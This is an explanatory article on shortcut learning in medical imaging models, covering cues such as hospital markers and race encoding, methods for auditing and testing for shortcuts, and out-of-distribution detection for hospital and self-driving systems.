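Olesen and colleagues identified shortcuts such as chest drains and heart monitor cables, which predict the label but are not signs of the disease. A model that relies on a shortcut can pass ordinary testing because developers usually take the test images from the same collection as the training images, so the shortcut predicts the label in both.

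Suppose technicians at one hospital mark portable X-rays with a "P", and the letter appears on 90% of images with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever the letter appears has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% there. At a second hospital, the letter appears on half of the images with pneumonia and half of those without, so both figures fall to 50%. A model that recognises diseased lungs could also score 90% on both measures at the first hospital, so those scores alone don't show whether a model relies on the letter or the lungs.

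*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. That definition fits the letter "P" but leaves out cues that work almost everywhere. For example, a model that identifies collapsed lungs from chest drains could score well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients at all of them.

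### Models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH hospital. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

The higher figure depended heavily on pneumonia being more common in Mount Sinai's images (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of all the pneumonia images, while NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUROC of about 0.86, the average of 91% and 80%. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images and got 0.861. When they tested the trained model on each hospital separately, so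 that the hospital gave no clue, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. The researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and on average 36 of the regions were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

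They then tested whether unequal prevalence made models rely on the hospital. They built five sets of data, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided:

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
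| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every unequal division raised the AUROC at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and none raised it in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

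The first models for detecting COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut. Developers often took all their positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models with 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

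Using sources from a single region did not prevent the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the Spanish images, all from the Valencia region, and these models did well on images from the same dataset but badly on the first collection. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, at different times. The researchers recommend that each institution supply both positive and negative cases (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

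That removes the hospital as a perfect clue, but shortcuts can also arise within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), and the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. A model built for one hospital could therefore learn to use the type of machine as a clue to pneumonia.

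### Auditing the data before training

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with the FDA. The work has since appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, G-AUDIT measures how much the attribute reveals about the label (its utility) and how well a program can recognise the attribute from the image (its detectability). An attribute needs both utility and detectability to be a likely shortcut.

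Utility is a quantity from information theory called mutual information:

Utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. For a yes-or-no label that is positive with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

ICT&health describes skin images from two clinics that used different cameras, one of which treated mainly patients at high risk of cancer. Suppose that each clinic supplied half the images, and that 40% of the lesions were malignant at the clinic with high-risk patients and 10% at the other. Overall, 25% are malignant, so the uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is 0.81 bits. Knowing the camera reduces this to an average of 0.72 bits, so the camera's utility is 0.09 bits. A utility that looks small can therefore reflect a large difference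 in cancer rates, here fourfold. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the score for chance and put it on a scale where 1 means that the attribute and label always match.

To measure detectability, they train a network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculate how much its predictions reveal about the true value. But a network could guess the camera by recognising cancer, since cancer is more common at the first clinic. When the attribute is correlated with the diagnosis in this way, they train separate networks on the malignant and benign images, so that recognising cancer no longer helps.

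These are their results for a public collection of 25,331 skin images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most suspicious attributes are technical ones that few people would think to check. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have inferred each image's original height from other traces, probably left by the camera or clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut in this collection. A model could still be less accurate on dark skin for another reason, such as too few examples.

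G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In two of three tasks on finding stigmatising language in medical notes, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In 34,386 intensive care records, missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, were among the most detectable attributes, and these may reflect a hospital's routines more than the patient's illness.

To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the skin images, with about the same utility as the real attributes. They trained a model on these images, then reversed the mark in the test images so that it always indicated the wrong answer. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.2. This test is close to a worst case, because a cue is unlikely to reverse completely in a real hospital.

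The audit identifies attributes that a model could learn to rely on, but it does not show whether a particular model has done so. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut or legitimate evidence. Age, for example, can be a real risk factor for a disease. The biggest limitation is that the audit needs records of each attribute. Drenkow and colleagues say that it would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but it could have done so only if somebody had recorded which patients had drains.

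Some attributes can be measured from the image itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates COVID-19 images from the others. Both properties did so in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but the programs found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. G-AUDIT is reasonably good at finding subtle cues once it has the right attribute. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version, used hundreds of trained models to show that that version could reliably identify almost imperceptible artificial marks.

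### Testing at outside sites

Developers can test a trained model on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. A large fall in performance is a warning to that hospital whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the patients and labels may also differ between hospitals. In the pneumonia study, for example, the Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

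DeGrave and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations. They trained simpler networks, in case the original ones were too complex, and the gap remained. They also considered that the images from scientific papers might show obvious disease, while some Spanish patients had tested positive for the virus but had clear lungs. The gap remained even when they counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so shortcuts were the best remaining explanation.

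Good results at an outside hospital can also mislead, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether an X-ray was taken from the front or the back, and these networks worked well at new hospitals. If both the training hospital and the new one X-ray very ill patients from the front more often, a COVID-19 model can use the view as a cue at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their COVID-19 models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

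A small external test may also miss a real drop in performance. A model trained only on Mount Sinai's images had an AUROC of 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 39 pneumonia cases in the Indiana test, this is not good evidence that the model worked equally well in both places.

The same limits apply when developers test a driving model in a new city. If nearly all the pedestrians recorded in both the original city and the new one are at crosswalks, a detector that relies partly on the painted stripes will do well in both. It may still miss someone who crosses elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did. Testing in the new city can reveal this shortcut only if the recordings there include enough people away from crosswalks.

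*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for developers who have no outside data to estimate how well a model will work elsewhere. Such an estimate can help a developer decide whether to continue, but a hospital still needs to test the model on its own patients.

### Changing one feature

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a suspected misleading cue is to change only that cue and see whether the answer changes. DeGrave and colleagues took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the small markers that show the patient's left or right side. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280, enough to reduce a predicted probability of 90% to about 3%. For the negative image, the odds rose by a factor of about a million.

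Cutting and pasting might disturb a model, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. In another image without COVID-19, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

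These results show that the marker and shoulder position influenced the model. But they come from a few images, so they don't show how often either cue determined the answer. To find that out, testers would need to repeat the swap across the whole test set and count how many answers changed.

Engineers test driving models in a similar way. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) added rain or fog to road images and changed their brightness, then checked whether three steering models still chose roughly the same angle. The road was the same, so a large change in steering was probably an error. This exposed thousands of such errors without anyone having to label the altered images.

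Darkening daytime images isolates the effect of light better than comparing day and night recordings, because the people and streets stay the same. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed more pedestrians at night, but the people and streets in the night images were also different. However, artificial darkness or rain may not look real. A model may fail because of an odd texture that no camera would record, or pass because the edited image lacks the reflections of a wet road. Testers therefore need some real night and rain recordings to check that the edited images give similar results.

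The method is especially easy to use with language models, because a tester only has to change a few words. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., Nature Medicine, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical facts, one without social details and 31 that described the patient as belonging to a particular group. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

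A model that changes its answer when a patient is described as homeless is not always wrong, since homelessness can affect which treatment is practical. Omar and colleagues therefore also compared the models' recommendations with doctors' judgements. A model can be biased even if its answer stays the same. The care management algorithm did not receive race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed its output, but it was still biased.

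### What heat maps leave out

A tester must think of a suspicious feature before changing it. Heat maps can help by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. In DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays, the maps often highlighted side markers, arrows and image corners, and the researchers used these results to choose what to edit. The maps also highlighted the lungs in some images, so the models may have used real signs of disease as well.

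A heat map shows where a model detected something, but not what it detected. If the map highlights the lungs, the model may have recognised pneumonia, or it may have responded to the image's sharpness or contrast, which affects the lungs as much as the rest of the image. A doctor who sees the lungs highlighted could easily be reassured even if the model is using a shortcut.

Heat maps can also miss much of the information that a model uses. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, then covered the regions that heat maps had highlighted. The AUROC fell but remained at 0.67 or higher. It should have fallen to about 0.5, which is chance level, if those regions had contained all the useful information.

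Some saliency maps barely depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned settings of image classifiers with random numbers. Several kinds of map changed a great deal, as they should, but others still traced the object's outlines much as before. Maps of the second kind can therefore look convincing even when the model has learned nothing.

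DeGrave and colleagues used a second method that can reveal a wider range of cues. They trained a program to make negative X-rays look like positive ones, and the reverse, and looked at what it changed. It altered the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but also the side markers and the edges of the image. The original models' answers usually changed when they were given the altered images. This shows that the models used some of the altered features, though not how much each one mattered.

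DeGrave and colleagues argue that developers should have to explain a medical model's answers before hospitals use it. Zech and colleagues are more sceptical and call heat maps inexact. The two views are compatible if developers use heat maps to identify possible misleading cues and then test each one by editing images. A heat map alone is not enough to show that a model doesn't rely on such cues. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also showed that clinicians may follow a model's wrong advice even when the map highlights something irrelevant.

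### Does a model that can recognise race use it?

Race is the hardest case because nobody has found the cue that models use to recognise it. In Gichoya and colleagues' study, models recognised whether patients identified as Asian, Black or White with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally can't do this. The obvious explanations accounted for little of the models' performance. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65.

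The information was also spread throughout the image. The models usually performed almost as well on a ninth of the image as on the whole. They still worked on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. The paper's experiments suggest that these predictions relied on other traits that happened to differ between racial groups.

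Gichoya and colleagues concluded that models appear to use race when they make a diagnosis. They did not measure new gaps in diagnostic accuracy but relied on gaps found in other studies, including the higher miss rates for Black patients that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. If a disease was more common or more often recorded in one group in the training data, recognising the group would help a model predict the label, just as recognising the hospital did.

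Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a model's ability to recognise race doesn't show that it uses race to make a diagnosis. A network turns an image into a list of numbers, and its last layer combines these into a diagnosis. Researchers often test whether the numbers encode race by training a new last layer to predict race from them. If this works, the numbers do encode race, but the original last layer may not use that information.

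For example, suppose the list has two numbers, a and b. The disease score is a + b, and the patient's race can be worked out from a − b. One patient has the values 3 and 1, and another has 1 and 3. A new layer can tell their races apart from the differences, 2 and −2, yet both patients have a disease score of 4.

Glocker and colleagues found that even networks with no medical training encoded race. These are the AUROCs they obtained by training a new last layer on one collection of chest X-rays:

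| What the network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on everyday photographs did as well on this test as the disease models, though it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. The test therefore can't show that the disease models had learned to do so. It can only help to rule race out, because if the new layer had failed, the original model probably could not have used race.

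Glocker and colleagues then looked for more direct evidence by comparing how the disease model's numbers varied with disease and with race. They saw no obvious overlap, but statistical tests found some associations, including one between being Black and the model's score for fluid around the lungs. They concluded that they had no strong evidence that the model used race, but could have missed a weak effect.

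They also checked whether gaps between groups came from the mix of patients. In the original test images, the model wrongly answered "no finding" for 23% of Black patients who had a disease, compared with 20% of White patients. When they resampled the images so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease, both figures were 20%. But the model still detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White patients. Differences in age and disease rates therefore explained the first gap but not the second, and the test doesn't show whether race caused the second.

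Later work has made the concern more serious but has not settled it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models for X-rays, skin images and eye scans in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased* reports that the chest X-ray models that best predicted demographic traits also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This would be expected if the models used those traits as shortcuts, but it is a correlation, and some other difference between the models could have increased both.

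Newer tools combine several tests. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 methods that look for shortcuts in a model's internal numbers. When researchers planted no shortcut, three of the methods raised a false alarm. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms but would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected. Glocker and colleagues' objection also still applies when the methods mainly detect that a trait is encoded, because a model can encode a trait without using it. In the foundation model Rad-DINO, for example, the numbers for men and women were almost completely separate, but a diagnostic program built on Rad-DINO could still ignore the difference.

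The best way to test whether a model uses the racial information in an X-ray would be to change only that information, but nobody knows how to do so without changing everything else. For now, Glocker and colleagues are right that encoding race doesn't prove a model uses it, and Gichoya and colleagues are right that encoding race makes such use possible and hard to prevent. A hospital can still protect its patients by comparing miss rates between racial groups and acting on any gap, whatever the mechanism.

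### Corrections that did not transfer

Developers who find that a model is less accurate for some groups can retrain it to reduce the gap. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to recognise fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Most of the models differed in accuracy between men and women, and between Black and White patients. The researchers tried two kinds of correction. One rewarded a model for improving on the group where it performed worst, and the other tried to remove demographic information from the numbers that the model used.

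Lab Manager reports that both training methods worked fairly well on new images from the Boston hospital, with little loss of overall accuracy. But when the team tested the corrected models on five collections of images from other hospitals, some again had large gaps between groups. Overall accuracy remained high, so a hospital that checked only this figure would have missed the gaps. The models trained to remove demographic information did slightly better at the new hospitals than those trained to improve on the worst-served group.

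A correction that works at one hospital may not work at another, probably because it fits the patients and equipment of the hospital that supplied the data. For example, if sex was linked to a certain type of X-ray machine there, retraining may balance the errors for that combination of sex and machine. The correction may then be wrong for a hospital that X-rays men and women on the same machines.

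Another approach is image augmentation, in which developers train a model on altered copies of its training images. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this made models fairer and less able to detect race. Altering the images can make a cue less reliable during training, but like other corrections, the method can fail if the next hospital has a cue that the alterations did not affect.

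According to the 2024 study, hospitals should test any purchased model on their own patients and, when they have enough data, train their own. Large hospitals may be able to do both, but a small one may have too few patients in some groups even to measure the gap, and is more likely to depend on a model corrected elsewhere.

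## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A model that works at one hospital may fail at another because the images there differ from its training images. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs one at a time, while the model is in use. An anomaly detector scores how unusual each input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It needs no label for the new input, so it can check a scan of a patient nobody has diagnosed yet or a camera image of an object a car is about to reach.

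### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar things

A classifier can only assign inputs to the categories its developers gave it. If they trained it on cats and dogs, it will label an aeroplane as one or the other. Its two probabilities won't necessarily be near 50%, because it was trained only to separate cats from dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an aeroplane may happen to have the features that separate them, in which case the classifier will give the wrong label with high confidence.

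A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, which works like a position in space. Training places boundaries between the categories, and confidence usually grows with distance from the nearest boundary. This calculation does not measure distance from the training images, so an image far from all of them can also be far from any boundary and be classified with high confidence.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a classifier was more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The classifier names the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it chose "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which involved different instruments. A rule that flagged low confidence would have tended to flag the familiar images first.

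### Three scores

Just before a classifier gives probabilities, it calculates a raw number for each class, called a logit. If z_k is the logit for class k, the probability of that class is:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest anomaly score is the **highest class probability**, the largest of these values. A low value raises a flag.

**Energy** uses the logits directly, and a high value raises a flag:

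E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

**Distance from the training data** uses the list of numbers f from which the classifier calculates its logits. The usual version is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average list for class c in the training data, and V describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If the list had only one number, D would be the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class average. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 has a distance of 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the same image would have a distance of only 1, because such values would be common.

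This invented example compares highest class probability and energy for a classifier with three classes:

| Object | Logits: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle | Highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 8, 3, 2 | 0.99 | −8.0 |
| Person astride a stationary bicycle | 6, 6, 1 | 0.50 | −6.7 |
| Mattress on the road | −3, −2, 3 | 0.99 | −3.0 |

Suppose a developer sets the detector to flag any object whose highest probability is below 0.7. It flags the person with the bicycle, a familiar sight with an ambiguous label, but accepts the mattress as a vehicle. The mattress gets a high probability because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and its "vehicle" logit is well above the other two. Energy also depends on how large the logits are, so a threshold of −5 flags only the mattress. But this threshold would also miss the mattress if the mattress produced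 a large logit.

### How researchers grade detectors

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. This measure averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so most papers also report FPR95.

In research on road anomalies, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. If a test has 100 anomalies and 1,000 ordinary inputs, and a threshold low enough to catch 95 of the anomalies also flags 300 ordinary inputs, FPR95 is 30%. In many other papers, including Gutbrod and colleagues', the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. An FPR95 of 30% then means that the detector misses 30% of anomalies.

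Average precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous, averaged over different levels of sensitivity. It can be very low even when the AUROC looks good. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.87 but an average precision of 6% for highest class probability on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a set of street images with small obstacles. The average precision is low because anomalies fill only a tiny part of each image.

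### Why most alarms are false

Anomalies are much rarer on real roads than in these tests. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies, wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames, and meets one true anomaly in every 10,000 frames. On average, those frames produce 0.95 true alarms and 5% of 9,999, or about 500, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.2%

At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames cover about 17 minutes of driving, and a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds. For half the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 0.01% with no loss of sensitivity.

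A car can ignore any alarm that does not last for several frames, which removes false alarms caused by a flicker or a blurred frame. This helps less with a manhole cover, which looks just as odd in the next frame, and it delays the response to a real obstacle.

In a hospital where one image in 100 is anomalous, a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be real, about 16%. Someone can often dismiss a false alarm by glancing at the image.

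### Finding strange objects on the road

Most road-anomaly detectors start from a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel probabilities for classes such as road, car and sky. The simplest method scores each pixel as 1 minus its highest class probability and treats high-scoring patches as possible anomalies. Newer methods add information about the scene. Yan and Elger's program outlines the road, looks for holes in the outlined area, and uses the image-and-text model CLIP to check whether each hole contains something ordinary, such as a car. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) adds a small network that focuses on the uncertain parts of the image and their surroundings.

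These results cover two public benchmarks and include those that Mu and colleagues report for PixOOD, another method published in 2026. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels the detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalous ones.

| Method | RoadAnomaly: average precision | RoadAnomaly: false alarms | Lost and Found: average precision | Lost and Found: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
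| Highest class probability | 21% | 68% | 6% | 46% |
| Yan and Elger | 76% | 29% | 75% | 11% |
| LARAD | 94% | 4.0% | 78% | 12% |
| PixOOD | 96% | 4.3% | 94% | 0.5% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't always hold on other images. On the anomaly track of another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, PixOOD's false-alarm rate was 54%, compared with 2.5% for LARAD. Testing PixOOD only on the two benchmarks in the table would not have revealed this.

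Even 4% of a 1,280 × 720 image is about 37,000 pixels, the area of about nine pedestrians each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. How much this matters depends on whether the pixels are scattered or form something that looks like an obstacle.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) shows that a program can score well on pixels but badly on objects. The program finds the road and marks low-confidence areas within it as possible obstacles. On one set of street videos, its average precision for pixels was 93%, but when the researchers grouped the pixels into objects, the F1 score was only 3%. F1 combines the share of real objects found with the share of alarms that are right, and is low if either is low. The false objects included many small fragments and the car's own bonnet. Removing the fragments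 raised the F1 score to 23%.

Varghese and colleagues then compared the estimated depth of each remaining object with the depth of the road around it. The program discards objects that are level with the road, such as manhole covers and painted markings, and this raised the score to 34%. Varghese and colleagues consider flat objects such as spills less dangerous than ones that stick up, which is often true, but the check can also discard a flat hazard such as deep water.

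An ordinary object can be an anomaly because of its location. A traffic cone belongs at the roadside but not in the middle of a lane, where a detector that looks for unusual textures may ignore it. Mu and colleagues made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of street scenes onto the road. Adding these images raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92% to 94%. Their detector still wrongly flagged a carriage and distant mountains, which had not appeared in its training scenes. It processed about 14 frames a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car at 30 mph would travel about a metre between frames.

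### Objects that never get a box

Segmentation gives every pixel a class, so there is always a score to check. But an object detector that draws boxes may draw none around an unfamiliar object, because it was trained to treat anything unlabelled as background. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring only the existing boxes cannot recover such an object.

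They used an image generator to add animals, household items and other unlikely objects to street scenes, then trained a detector to recognise them as an extra class. They compared it with one trained only on ordinary objects, counting any box it drew around an anomaly as a success:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training: anomalies found | Ordinary training: false alarms | Extra class: anomalies found | Extra class: false alarms |
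|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 142 of 557 | 144 | 474 of 557 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 445 of 731 | 6,772 | 419 of 731 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 553 of 1,928 | 3,932 | 1,245 of 1,928 | 2,565 |

The extra class more than tripled the number of anomalies found on RoadObstacle, whose images resemble the training scenes. On RoadAnomaly, which has web images of things such as a flock of sheep, the new detector found slightly fewer anomalies but raised far fewer false alarms. Half of its alarms on RoadObstacle were still false, even though people collected those images because they contain obstacles.

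### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on 14 medical datasets. They used three classifiers, for cells in tumours, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The hardest and most important tests used unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, such as another type of tumour or a brain damaged by a stroke. These are the AUROCs on those tests:

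| Score | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Distance, one layer of the network | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Distance, several layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Detectors that used the highest class probability or energy did about as well as guessing. Such methods tend to do better on everyday photographs, while methods based on distance did better on the medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that this may be because medical images vary less and medical classifiers have fewer classes, but they did not test the explanation. A developer choosing a detector for a hospital should therefore not rely on its results on photographs.

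The 0.96 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because researchers tuned that method with examples of unfamiliar images, and a hospital can't supply examples of every anomaly it will meet. The method also responds strongly to changes in equipment and staining, which show up in the early layers of a network. It did much worse when the tumour cells came from the same scanner and institution as the training images and only the type of tumour had changed. It could therefore flag images from a new scanner on which the classifier works well and miss a disease the classifier has never seen.

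Newer detectors use models trained on much broader data. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one on more than 14,700 microscope slides. It screens slides for a program that distinguishes the two most common types of lung cancer. The detector represents each type by a written description and one example slide, and flags any slide that resembles neither. For breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, its AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99, higher than that of any of the 40 other methods they tested.

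However, when the threshold was set to accept 95% of slides from the two lung cancers, about a quarter of the breast cancer slides also passed. Rare lung cancers were even harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the distance score. A hospital would most want to catch these rare cancers because their slides will routinely be sent to a lung cancer program, which is unlikely to receive breast tissue.

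### Smoke and a flooded lane

Two robotaxi recalls in 2026 show when a better anomaly detector might help. In one, Zoox recalled vehicles that could handle smoke incorrectly. Smoke is a good candidate for anomaly detection because it is uncommon on roads and can hide objects or look like one. If the detector flagged smoke, the rest of the software could rely less on the cameras.

Smoke is also a difficult case. Road benchmarks mostly contain solid objects with clear outlines, such as animals and lost cargo, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector will recognise smoke. The surgical videos offer a rough comparison, because instruments that seal tissue produce smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues tested whether detectors could separate images with moderate smoke from clear ones. The energy score had an AUROC of only 0.24, which means it usually rated the smoky images as more familiar.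 The smoke was often away from the instruments, and training a network to name instruments does little to make it represent the background. A road model trained to recognise cars and pedestrians might miss drifting smoke for the same reason. Developers would need to test the model on real smoke, and on steam, exhaust and fog to measure false alarms.

The other recall was for the Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. They lacked a rule for stopping when the water might be too deep to cross. A perfect anomaly detector would not have fixed this, because the cars had already detected the water. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar gap, since it could label an object "other" but then treated it as stationary.

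### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

A hospital or car company mainly wants to catch errors, which is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect anomaly detector, and even that missed some errors because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at finding wrong answers.

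Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs that do cause errors. They trained a skin cancer classifier on photographs without ink, then tested it on photographs in which doctors had marked the skin with ink. The distance score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black. Yet black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points, and purple ink by 20. Across the ink colours, loss of accuracy correlated only weakly with ease of detection (0.39), although there were too few colours to establish this firmly.

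The distance formula may explain this, because it gives little weight to features that vary a lot in the training data, and colour tends to affect those features. A large change in colour may therefore add little to the distance. Removing the colour-sensitive features narrowed the gap for several methods.

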